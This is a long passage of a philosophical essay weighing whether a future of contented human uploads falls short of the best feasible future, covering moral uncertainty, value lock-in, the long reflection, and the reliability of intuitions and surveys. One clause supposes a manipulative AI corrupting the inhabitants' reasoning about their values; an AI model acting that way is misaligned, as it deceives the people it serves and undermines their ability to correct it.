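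Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the method in the first row because it makes the weight of a theory depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. If the best feasible future always counts as 1, anyone who learned this should have given the unbounded theory less than a billionth of its former weight in choices whose effects were of a known size, which seems absurd. The same objection applies to the other methods that fix the scale by the best or worst futures. Forethought prefers to compare theories in pairs, or to adjust them so that value varies by the same amount across outcomes on each theory. Both methods give the unbounded theory more influence than the simple average does.

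But letting the theories with the highest stakes dominate can make almost every future look worthless. Suppose you think the best use of matter might be a thousand times as good as an ordinary one, and you give some credence to its being a hundred thousand or ten billion times as good. Forethought points out that we know too little to be a hundred times more confident in each of these theories than in the next. If the stakes grow faster than your confidence shrinks, the expected value of the best use has no finite limit. The upload future would then score zero by comparison, but so would almost everything else, including common-sense utopia, so the argument gives little reason to object to the upload future in particular.

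A real attempt at the best future could also end in something worse than extinction, which the simple gamble leaves out. Forethought compares a safe plan with an ambitious one:

| Plan | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Suppose that "near-best" means the best feasible future and "dystopia" means the worst. With the simple average, the safe plan scores about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, which is far worse than extinction. The ambitious plan scores so low because it has a 10% chance of the worst future, which is worth −10,000 on one theory. With pairwise comparison, where the best future is worth about 3,300, the safe plan scores about 170 and the ambitious one about 1,670, roughly ten times as much.

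These methods give very little guidance to someone who is unsure about both ethics and the odds. She might reasonably look for a plan that doesn't force the choice. If humanity could begin with contented uploads and keep most of the galaxies in reserve while it searched for something better, it would have the safety of the first option and much of the promise of the second.

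## Whether the inhabitants could still change their world

Two varied upload futures could be identical on the first day. The same people live in the same cities, have the same friends and are equally content. In one, the open world, they can rewrite the rules of their surroundings, alter their own minds and eventually decide to use some of the galaxies for something else. In the other, the fixed world, a machine that nobody can overrule keeps everything within limits set by the builders. An inhabitant of the fixed world would not notice the limits until she tried to cross one, which might not happen for a thousand years.

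If a future of contented uploads falls far short of the best feasible one, a world its inhabitants could still change might later reach that better future, but a fixed world could not. A person could therefore welcome the changeable world and call the fixed one a disaster, even if the lives in both were identical at the time.

### Wei Dai's condition for a utopia

Slepnev's simple virtual world is fixed, because an AI with a permanent goal runs it. Wei Dai replied with questions he thought nobody had answered yet. With enough atoms for ten human-like brains, is it better to build all ten, or one giant brain with far more complex thoughts? Are there experiences many times better than any we can imagine that need no extra matter? Should the rest of the universe go to new people, or to longer and better lives for those who already exist? For Dai, a utopia would have to let him become smart enough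 to answer these questions and let the answers change what happened in the world. Otherwise, he thought, that world could still be a disaster relative to the universe's potential.

Slepnev agreed with most of this but gave the strongest reply he could. He argued that our minds can only judge situations close to normal ones. Suppose ordinary situations lie between 0 and 1 on a line, and all possible situations lie between −100 and 100. A messy rule for judging the ordinary ones can be extended to the rest in more than one way, and people's philosophical views already differ far more about strange cases than about familiar ones. If an enhanced version of Slepnev emailed him to say it had found something bizarre and enormously valuable, he wouldn't trust it much, because its opinion would depend on arbitrary choices somebody made while enhancing him.

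This is a problem for anyone who expects smarter minds to settle what is valuable. But filling 20 billion galaxies with human lives isn't a normal situation either. Designers who decide that human-sized minds are the right minds to repeat on that scale are already using their judgement far beyond familiar cases, and nobody could correct them in a world that can't be changed.

Slepnev had also said that questions about population could probably wait until the immediate danger was over. Dai took this to mean that people living in the virtual world could later change the AI's values. He would have been happy with that, as long as bugs, gradual drift or a manipulative AI didn't corrupt their reasoning. Slepnev said he had instead imagined that the inhabitants would settle such questions by negotiating with one another under the rules of their world, and that the AI's goal would stay the same.

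Slepnev preferred a fixed goal because it would be easier to specify. The main alternative was an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and acts on it. Slepnev thought this would require extracting everyone's preferences, extrapolating them, checking them for coherence and translating them into physics. His plan avoided these steps, though it still required translating consciousness into physics. Dai pointed out that the plan would lose this advantage if the inhabitants could change the goal, because the designers would then have to make sure that the inhabitants eventually reached the right conclusions about their own values.

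So Slepnev's world is easier to build partly because its inhabitants can't change it. They could agree on how many children to have, within the rules, but not to give a galaxy to one giant brain.

### How a happy world could become permanent

A world can stay the same even if nobody prevents its inhabitants from changing it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill notes that in some of the most important cases, the people in power could change their society but never will. A contented population might easily behave this way.

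The most direct way to prevent change is for a government to write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and put the army and police under that AI's control. The government would store copies of the AI in several places so that no accident could destroy them all. If later versions seemed to be drifting, it could reload the original and consult it. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

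With uploads, the builders could put the same protection into the virtual environment itself. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* describes an environment that blocks any action that would change who is in power, or resets itself to an earlier state. Somebody outside could still hack or destroy the server, but after a long period of expansion, the server might be light-years from anyone who wanted to.

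Exact copying would remove another source of change, which is that rulers die and their successors disagree with them. If Stalin could have uploaded himself in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A kinder founding generation could have a similar effect without meaning to. If its members never died and occupied all the hardware, there would be no room for younger people who might notice what their elders got wrong.

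People might also make their own beliefs and desires permanent. A believer could make her faith unshakeable, or give herself a desire to obey a teacher and a desire never to lose it. Forethought suggests that there could be strong social pressure to do this, for instance to prove that you could never be tempted by a view your community finds repellent. In the adjusted version of the upload future, the builders have already done something similar to the inhabitants, who could have every legal right to change their world but no wish to do so.

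The galaxies may be allocated only once. If a star system is much easier to defend than to capture, whoever claims it first can keep it indefinitely. A race, an auction or a formal scheme could decide who gets what, but each would favour whoever was fast, rich or influential at the time. This could happen surprisingly early. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other reachable galaxy.

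A government might keep power for a billion years without planning that far ahead at the start. It could secure its position for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, 27 of them would cover more than a billion years. But each step would have to be very reliable. With a 95% chance of surviving each period, the government would have only about a 25% chance of surviving all 27.

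### Doubts that anything lasts that long

Robin Hanson thinks a lasting lock-in of values is unlikely. He argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlast all their members, yet their values change a lot. Individual people change their minds, and software degrades over time. To freeze values everywhere, one power would have to both keep its own values stable and take over the world, and Hanson sees little reason to expect this. Even then, he thinks it would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

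Tomasik suggests in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that a society's goals may not be written down anywhere. If they emerge from millions of agents pursuing different aims, there is no single thing to copy and protect. Digital minds are also easier to edit than brains, so values might drift faster than they do now unless somebody worked hard to prevent it. Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving goals is hard, but he isn't sure.

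There are some good replies to this. Software often rots because the systems around it change, and a civilisation that controlled all its hardware could stop changing it. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky suggests keeping several copies of anything important and using them to reverse any accidental change. He also points out that an open society keeps getting new chances to become a fixed one, whereas a few years of determined effort might fix a society forever. If the chance were 1% per century, an open society would have about a 50% chance of becoming fixed within 7,000 years.

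Karnofsky agrees with Hanson that competition between societies is the source of change most likely to survive. But such change wouldn't satisfy Dai, who wanted the world to change because its inhabitants had learned something. If values merely drift, the uploads have no more control over their future than they would under a caretaker. A billion years of lock-in would also do a lot of damage if the civilisation burned fuel that a wiser one could have used better.

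### A long pause for thought

One way to avoid making the wrong thing permanent is to think for a very long time first. MacAskill and Ord call this the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a flourishing society would be. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a Global Priorities Institute description in which this period lasts perhaps tens of thousands of years before an irreversible choice such as spreading to the stars. Other proposals range from centuries to millions of years.

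In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one form of viatopia, his term for a society that is on track for a near-best future without knowing what that future looks like. He compares it to a teenager who gets a good education before choosing a career. Every generation has been confident about its ideal society, and later generations have found those ideals appalling, so he expects the same of any utopia we design now. By this reasoning, filling every galaxy with uploads is a bad plan, but a modest society of uploads could be a good place for the long reflection.

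Uploads would be well suited to reflection and debate. Karnofsky imagines people sending copies of themselves to study different sides of a philosophical question and report back. They could also have two copies hear the same argument from speakers who appear to differ in race or sex, and so learn about their own prejudices. If uploads thought a thousand times faster than we do, a million years of debate would take a thousand calendar years. On Ord's figures, that delay would put only about 3,000 of the 20 billion galaxies out of reach.

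In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) objects that the pause might never end. Within a few decades, ordinary choices add up to changes that are too expensive to reverse, so preventing irreversible change for centuries would require a very intrusive world government. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. A defender can reply that the government only has to prevent changes that are irreversible *in principle*, such as extinction. Hanson answers that reversibility is a matter of cost, so it isn't clear where to draw that line.

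It is also hard to imagine today's governments agreeing to stop for ten thousand years. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests starting with a month. During a one-month pause in AI development, or a one-month convention to write a constitution, the participants might realise they needed longer and extend it. This is the same process as lock-in escape velocity, used for a better purpose. A commenter also saw the resemblance, and said that constitutions lasting a month, then a year, then longer might describe a slide into lock-in.

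### Whether reflective people would agree

A pause is useful only if people go on to reach a better outcome, and Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would. If so, an upload world worth 0.01 but still open to change might eventually reach 0.9.

MacAskill and Moorhouse take this hope seriously in *Convergence and Compromise*. Factual mistakes and bad reasoning may explain much of today's moral disagreement, and AI advisers could help people correct both. People would also be millions of times richer. Most of us quickly run out of ways to spend money on ourselves, so even those who care only a little about doing good might end up devoting nearly all their resources to it.

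They still think widespread agreement is unlikely. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will be close together whichever way they go, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. People's views today are still near the starting point. Uploads could alter themselves in many different ways and consult advisers with different training, so their views could end up much further apart. Wealth might not help much either. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes earn, and some people might want more galaxies just to have a larger collection.

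The argument applies whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, they might be so alien that people would avoid learning them, or wouldn't care once they did. If there aren't, two people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same answer. Even two committed hedonists could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best, and a universe built around one hedonist's choice could contain almost nothing the other values.

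Much past moral progress happened because mistreated people protested. Minds that don't exist yet can't protest, and builders could design digital servants who never complain, so a society of contented uploads could go on neglecting both groups without facing any protest from them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a small group wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group could take all the other galaxies, and each would get almost everything it wanted. Some groups could share the same resources. Hedonists who want bliss and others who want wisdom might agree to create minds that are very blissful and very wise.

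Trade works less well when several groups each want to use every galaxy in a particular way. Two people who want to fill the universe with temples to different gods have little to offer each other. Forethought makes a rough guess about how much people with the right view would control if value does grow in proportion to resources. If one person in a thousand cares about doing good in the relevant way, such people might make up one in a hundred of those with unlimited appetites for resources. With 1% of the galaxies, they would raise an upload future's score from 0.01 to only about 0.02.

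Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat a great many animals. Forethought warns that, on views that give suffering extra weight, carrying out even a few such threats could wipe out most of the future's value. In a fixed world with a decent caretaker, Alice couldn't make the threat.

### What openness can cost

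If the inhabitants could still change their world, it could get worse as well as better. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith asks whether good values would survive open competition. Often they could, because someone who wants happy people can gather resources as ruthlessly as someone who wants paperclips, and behave differently only when using them.

Carlsmith worries about one exception, "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A person who wanted to live in that galaxy would never do this, and neither would a paperclip maximiser. No one can bargain with locusts to slow down, because burning things is what they want.

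Locust-like uploads would need only a small growth advantage to become half the population. If they began as one in a billion and multiplied 1% a year faster than everyone else, this would take about 2,100 years. Preventing it by restricting competition would require a power able to stop locusts in every galaxy, and such a power could probably stop anyone else too. Hanson makes this complaint about central powers in general. He thinks that those strong enough to protect a long reflection could themselves cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

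### What the difference is worth

Let *u* be the value of the upload future on the gamble scale. The fixed world is worth *u*. Suppose the open world has a chance *p* of eventually becoming the best feasible future and a chance *d* of ending in extinction, and otherwise stays as it is. It is worth more than the fixed world if

*p*(1 − *u*) > *d* × *u*.

The table shows how large *p* has to be compared with *d*. The last column replaces extinction with a future as bad as the best one is good.

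| Value of the upload future | If failure means extinction | If failure means a future worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | *p* above about 0.01 × *d* | *p* above 1.02 × *d* |
| 0.5 | *p* above *d* | *p* above 3 × *d* |
| 0.9 | *p* above 9 × *d* | *p* above 19 × *d* |

Critics who score the upload future at 0.01 consider the fixed world an existential catastrophe already, but not yet the open one. If the worst that can happen is extinction, they should nearly always prefer the open world, even at odds of almost a hundred to one against success. If openness could lead to something as bad as the best future is good, they should prefer it only when success is at least slightly more likely than failure.

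People who value the upload future for its good lives have more to lose if the inhabitants can change their world. On the total view, they should still prefer the open world if it is likely enough to produce much more wellbeing. Someone who only wants a future above a certain standard already has one in the fixed world, so they have no reason to take the risk. The same is true on a bounded view that scores the upload future at almost 1.

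People who think a life can be bad however content it feels may see a difference, even on the first day, between a world its inhabitants can change and one they can't. If having a real say over your world is good in itself, everyone in the fixed world lacks something, including those who never try to change anything. A hedonist would disagree, because the first day feels the same in both worlds, and would care only about what comes later. A desire theorist would ask whether the inhabitants want that control, and unaltered human uploads probably would.

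The builders could also make some rules permanent and leave the rest open to change. Karnofsky suggests that the technology that could keep a dictator in power could instead guarantee basic rights or prevent any dictator from ever taking over. MacAskill accepts that society may have to lock in a few institutions to prevent something worse. A permanent ban on torture, or a right to move to another society, would rule out very little that anyone should want.

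But even without a caretaker, it would be hard to change a universe that was already full. By then 10^44 people would be living on the hardware, and a civilisation that discovered a much better use for it could hardly switch them all off. It could invite them to grow into something new, but some would refuse. Unsettled galaxies would be much easier to put to better use.

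## How far present-day intuitions can be trusted

A universe full of uploads would be so hard to change that people would have to judge it before anyone had lived in it. Many people already react strongly to the idea of contented minds in boxes. Some recoil, while others see nothing to dislike. Nearly every argument about the upload future, even a mathematical one, relies on such a reaction at some point, because somebody has to decide whether the conclusion is believable.

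Our reaction to a future is evidence of how good it would be only if we would react differently to a better or worse one. There are several reasons to doubt that we would.

### The apes and the bananas

In 2015 Bostrom imagined the great apes debating whether to evolve into humans. Their main argument in favour is that humans could have a lot of bananas. The apes are right about the bananas, but they can't count music, mathematics or friendship by letter as reasons because they have no idea these things could exist.

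Carlsmith uses the story to argue against utopias that look like the present with the problems removed. One of his friends hopes to spend the far future on a giant pile of pizza, playing video games. Carlsmith thinks plans like this are wrong about the scale of what is possible, as well as the details. The varied upload future looks like such a plan, because it offers cities, friends and good food without cancer. We may find it attractive mainly because we can picture it.

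*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) tells a similar story about a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, who consider raising their intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or humour, and Bostrom and Ord think we may be missing things just as wonderful.

But humans tell both stories and judge the outcome by human standards. An ape that cared about fruit and its troop might watch us commute and conclude that evolution had made us worse off. The stories show that a mind can overlook goods it can't conceive of, which is a good reason for modesty. They don't show that an equally large step above us exists, or that we would value it if it did. Carlsmith also admits that a utopia described only as beyond our comprehension loses its appeal, because it isn't connected to anything people care about.

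### A better world might frighten us

Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) argues that Benjamin Franklin, if brought to the present, would probably agree that life had improved but still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. The essay predicts that a successful future would disturb us in the same way *because* it would be better than the present. People in the 16th century set cats on fire for entertainment, and someone who enjoyed that might find our objections very strange.

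Yudkowsky tested the idea by inventing a world in which he would feel out of place. Whenever he thought of a change that was arguably good but offended him, he added it. For example, this world has no science textbooks, and discussing science in public is as rude as giving away the end of a film. To his surprise, he liked the result better than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to look sober and safe. He began to suspect that his older, reassuring vision was good news mainly for people who live in constant danger of death.

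This is one author's reaction to his own story, so it isn't strong evidence. Yudkowsky also warns against concluding that an idea is right because it shocks people, since most possible changes make things worse. A Roman who saw Europe after the empire collapsed would have been horrified too, with good reason.

The arithmetic shows how little we learn from being shocked. Suppose that 10% of the futures very different from ours are better than the present, that 90% of the better ones would shock us, and that 95% of the worse ones would. If a future shocks us, the probability that it is better is

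(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095.

The shock has lowered the probability from 10% to 9.5%. With numbers like these, someone who recoils from uploaded minds has learned almost nothing about whether a future filled with them would be bad, and someone who likes the idea because it upsets conventional people has learned nothing useful either.

### Numbers nobody can picture

Past a certain size, all numbers feel much the same. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, illustrates this with a joke about a man who panics when an astronomer says the Sun will burn out in five billion years, then relaxes when she repeats the figure, because he thought she had said five million. In one well-known study, people offered roughly the same amount of money to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, an effect psychologists call scope insensitivity.

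We are also bad at multiplying small amounts. Huemer imagines folding a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half 50 times. Most people guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles. He thinks we make the same mistake when we feel that no number of modestly good lives could be worth as much as a million wonderful ones.

Huemer identifies two other distortions that apply to uploads. When we compare worlds, we tend to imagine living in each and ask which we would prefer, which ignores how many other people get to live. We also find it hard to tell a slightly good life from a slightly bad one, because we have to weigh so many things. A small error in judging one upload's life could lead us to count 10^54 such lives as good when they are bad, or the reverse.

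Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, replies to Huemer and others that evidence such as the bird study shouldn't make us distrust our judgements about large populations. *Intuitions about large number cases* defends the common view that no number of very mild hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, is worse than two years of torture for one person. It argues that this view has decent support that doesn't depend on picturing a huge number.

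Huemer suggests shrinking the example until we can grasp it. People who would choose fifty years of ecstasy over any length of mild pleasure often change their minds when the ecstasy lasts one second. Similarly, we could compare a village of a hundred contented uploads with a village of a hundred minds that have far richer lives. Most of us can form an opinion about that without imagining galaxies. But this comparison doesn't show whether a billion villages are a billion times as good as one, and much of the disagreement about the upload future is about that question.

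Scope insensitivity is a good reason to ignore the feeling that 10^54 lives can't matter much more than 10^11. But it gives us no reason to think that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of lives, because people who can't feel the difference between two numbers also have no intuition about how much that difference is worth.

### Expectations that keep moving

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare our judgements of the future to the hedonic treadmill. Someone thinks her life would be almost perfect if she got a certain job. When she gets it, she is pleased for a while, but then her expectations adjust and she notices how much else could be better. The paper suggests that a future just within reach could seem nearly perfect for the same reason. Once we were used to it, we might see another large improvement ahead, and then another. The best future would then be much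 further away than it looks now.

The comparison weakens any confidence that contented uploads would be close to the best possible future. But it helps critics less than it first appears to, because if people's expectations would rise in any world, they would feel that something better was possible even in the best one. Their restlessness would therefore not show how much better things could get.

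Forethought also points out that although the treadmill makes people notice what they lack, a future could lose most of its value without making anyone discontented. For instance, hardly anyone today feels deprived because the population isn't larger. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that reasoning clearly about the value of the future is very hard, and that biases do more damage where experience and theory can't correct them.

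### Staying near what we know

Slepnev's answer to this difficulty was to aim for the best *normal* future, because nothing has ever tested our values on the strange ones.

A small example shows why ordinary cases can't settle the extreme ones. Let *x* measure how far a situation is from nothing at all, with everything in human experience between 0 and 1. Two rules for assigning value are

*f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = *x* − 0.01*x*(*x* − 1).

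When *x* is between 0 and 1, the two rules never differ by more than 0.0025, so no ordinary choice would reveal which one a person followed, and that question might not even have an answer. But at *x* = 100, the first rule gives a value of 100 and the second gives 1.

We could call *f* more natural because it is simpler, just as scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. But in science, a later measurement can show that the simpler theory was wrong. If there are no moral facts independent of us, there is no comparable way to test whether *f* is wrong.

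Filling the universe with ordinary lives isn't a normal situation either, so Slepnev's caution supports less than he used it to argue. If we trust our judgement only near ordinary cases, we should be most comfortable with a modest society of uploads that leaves the other galaxies alone. Slepnev said that avoiding the waste of the universe's potential was a harder problem that needed a different approach. He thought the most promising was Dai's, which is to work out how philosophical questions can be answered at all.

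Critics who want to go further than Slepnev have to correct our familiar intuitions somehow, and the corrections also come from us. Huemer's own case against one intuition is a good example. He compares three worlds:

| World | Population and wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million |
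| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million |

Population A is small and very happy. A+ makes those people slightly happier and adds many others whose lives are barely worth living, so it seems better than A. Z has the same number of people as A+ but more total wellbeing, shared equally, so it seems better than A+, even though everyone's life in Z is only just worth living. It follows that Z is better than A, but most people would say A is better. Huemer thinks we should give up that intuition, while others keep it and reject one of the steps. Either way, people are using some of their intuitions to overrule others, and they have no independent standard for deciding which to trust.

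We can still have good reasons to correct an intuition. People once found it obvious that strangers mattered less than neighbours, and many changed their minds because this view conflicted with beliefs they held more firmly. But even a wish to embrace all values equally has its own origins, and following it completely would leave us with no preferences about the future.

### Asking wiser versions of ourselves

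The main alternative to Slepnev's plan was Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He calls this coherent extrapolated volition, where "coherent" means roughly that people's improved wishes agree. On this proposal, whether the recoil from boxes is prejudice or insight depends on whether people would still feel it after learning more and thinking longer.

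Bensinger, who helped Soares sort possible futures into classes, is optimistic about this. He would start by giving every human equal weight, then switch to a better weighting if the process produced one. He even expects that extrapolating from his brain alone would give the same final answer as extrapolating from everyone's, because he would want other people's wishes to count and his selfish wishes would use almost none of the universe's resources.

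But somebody has to choose whose wishes to start from and how to improve them, and the people choosing would have today's intuitions. The answer might depend on those choices. A person who reads the hedonists first might then see everything in terms of pleasure, but if they had read the same books in another order, they might have become a lifelong defender of friendship. If both versions are well informed and approve of how they reached their views, nothing about the original person determines which one to believe.

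Researchers could use uploads to test whether the order in which a person reads books affects what she concludes. They could start a thousand copies of one person, give them all the same books in different orders, and compare their conclusions after a century. If 990 agreed, the order probably wouldn't matter much for that person. If they split into a dozen schools of thought, "what she would want" would have no single meaning.

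Even if each person's extrapolated wishes were perfectly clear, the group's might not be. Suppose that humanity divides into three equal groups after long reflection:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uploads | Hedonium | Wild nature |
| 2 | Hedonium | Wild nature | Uploads |
| 3 | Wild nature | Uploads | Hedonium |

Two thirds prefer uploads to hedonium, two thirds prefer hedonium to wild nature, and two thirds prefer wild nature to uploads. Whatever the AI builds, a majority would rather have something else. The groups could divide up the galaxies, but that bargain wouldn't show what humanity really wants.

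When extrapolation gives one answer, it seems a much better guide than a first reaction. Nobody knows how to do it yet, but people can already use simpler tests that remove one bias at a time.

### The reversal test

The status quo bias that kept students from swapping a mug for chocolate also affects larger choices. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with cheaper but much less reliable service. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the group with reliable service and 58% of the group with less reliable service chose what they already had, and under 6% of each chose what the other group had.

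Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to check for this bias. Anyone who thinks that both increasing and decreasing some quantity would be bad needs to explain why its present level is the best one nearby. A quantity that can take many values usually has only a few levels that are better than those around them, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

Computers supplied none of a medieval farmer's experience, they supply several hours of it a day for many people now, and they would supply all of an upload's. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer supplying everything can ask whether less than today's amount would be an improvement. Plenty of people would say yes, and they pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Someone who wants neither more nor less has to explain what is special about the present amount. Bostrom and Ord say that Michael Sandel, a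 philosopher who opposes genetic enhancement, also passes, because he seems to want parents to have *less* influence over their children's traits than they have now.

We can also change the starting point, as De Brigard did with the experience machine. Suppose that 10^44 contented uploads already exist, and somebody proposes moving them into bodies on planets. Almost anyone would call the proposal monstrous. On Shulman and Bostrom's example figures, the same energy supports 120 times as much life in digital form, so more than 99% of the uploads would have to die, and the rest would become vulnerable to toothache and dementia.

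Wanting to leave the uploads in their computers does not show that uploading is good, because moving them into bodies would kill most of them, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the harms of a transition can justify leaving things alone. So suppose that energy is plentiful, the move is painless, the new bodies stay healthy and nobody loses a friend. The choice is now much closer. If you would still leave the uploads in their computers and would also leave us in our bodies, you may just be favouring whichever arrangement came first. If you would move them, perhaps because you doubt that they are conscious or because you want people to live among real forests, your objection to uploading still stands.

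Bostrom and Ord's Double Reversal Test is meant to take account of such drawbacks. In their example, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people undergo a permanent gene therapy that restores the intelligence they lost. Years later the poison fades, so everyone is about to become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord infer that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

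The double reversal test works less well when the quantity is the number of people. Suppose a critic thinks that ten billion people is about right. Infertility halves the population, and society creates five billion uploads to make up the difference. Then fertility recovers, and the population heads towards 15 billion. Few people would delete the uploads to get back to ten billion, because that would kill them. But someone can refuse to kill them without thinking there was ever a reason to create extra people. Bostrom and Ord say the test already allows for person-affecting ethics. That seems right when we change how clever people are, but not when we change who exists.

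The size of the change is another problem. Bostrom and Ord concede that the simple test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak. Going from 10^10 people to 10^44 is about as large a change as anyone has proposed. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that defenders of the status quo can meet its burden of proof in a way the two overlooked.

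The reversal test may be a bigger problem for people who like the upload future. Bostrom and Ord designed it to assess changes in intelligence, and a plan to fill every galaxy with unaltered human minds fixes intelligence at our level. Its defenders presumably wouldn't want to make the uploads slightly less intelligent. If they don't want to make them slightly more intelligent either, they have to explain why our level is better than the levels just above and below it. They can't just appeal to evolution, because it selects for having descendants, which often conflicts with living well. They could say that a large enough change would turn the uploads into different people, but that is a weak reason to reject a small change.

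### What surveys have found

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. The first, which had 474 participants after exclusions, described a world of 1,000 people. Some are always extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest are always extremely unhappy, with feelings like torture. The researchers asked what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. When everyone had the same mixture of happy and unhappy moments, the answer was 75%.

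The participants may have thought that torture is simply more intense than love. In the next experiment, the researchers therefore gave 356 people a scale from −100 to 100, where 1 is a very mild form of happiness and −1 a very mild form of unhappiness. The last column of this table shows the percentage at which total wellbeing would be zero if "mild" means 1 or −1:

| The happy people | The unhappy people | Average percentage required | Percentage for a total of zero |
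|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |

The answers change in the right direction, but by far too little. In the third row, a world with 820 mildly happy people and 180 in the worst agony imaginable has a total of −17,180, yet the average participant would accept it. In the fourth, participants would reject a world where 600 people are in perfect bliss and 400 feel very slightly below neutral. Participants may have taken "mild" to mean more than 1, but even if it meant 10, the last two break-even figures would be 91% and 9%. People seem to have paid more attention to how many were happy than to how happy they were. If so, we could learn very little from popular approval of the upload future about how it compares with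 a future of much happier minds.

People were stricter about creating a world than about judging one that exists. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that when Caviola's team asked about pressing a button to create a new world, people on average wanted roughly 100 happy lives for each unhappy one. An upload future with one tormented person in a billion would easily meet both standards. But the researchers asked about proportions, and someone who accepts ten unhappy people out of 1,000 might not accept 10^35 of them.

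Other answers were unstable. Participants valued both total and average wellbeing, and some thought it better to add new suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, they gave more weight to the total. They also thought it was good to create happy people. But in an earlier survey that Caviola and colleagues describe, only 46% thought a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one, and 35% thought so when the lives were merely good. Some respondents worried about overpopulation, a reasonable concern on Earth but one that has little to do with empty galaxies.

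In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, Reinstein calls the experiments a strong start that needs follow-up. Stijn Bruers, one of the evaluators, has only weak confidence in the finding that people think creating a happy person is as good as creating an unhappy one is bad, because he expects their answers to depend on which other options they can choose.

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) gave 952 people in four studies versions of a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy each to a computer. When they finish, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. People more sensitive to sexual disgust and more concerned with purity were more likely to condemn him. People who feared death were more accepting, as were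 those who condemned suicide. Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval. It didn't seem to matter whether the mind ended up in a computer, an android or a chimpanzee, or whether the body died.

PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021) also reports that people higher in Machiavellianism tend to be more supportive of mind upload. Laakasuo told the site that his team had repeatedly found the link between sexual disgust and attitudes to mind upload but still couldn't explain it. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues add in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality* that people's beliefs about an afterlife and the meaning of existence also predict whether they approve.

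Disgust that presumably evolved to help people choose mates is unlikely to track whether an upload has a good life, and approval that comes from fearing death or reading science fiction isn't much more reliable. But the evidence for these influences comes from correlations between people, which don't show that disgust is anyone's only reason for objecting. A squeamish person might also have noticed that the scientist's body is dead. The story is also about one man's choice, and a reader could defend his right to upload himself while thinking that a universe of uploads would be dreadful. Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey doesn't settle whether such a universe would be good. They asked experts whether brain simulations could have experiences, and a mind can have experiences without its world being good.

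### What is left for each side

People often argue that intuitions are unreliable when responding to those who find the upload future horrible. The same argument equally weakens a confident belief that something a hundred times better exists, because both judgements concern situations far outside anything that shaped our values.

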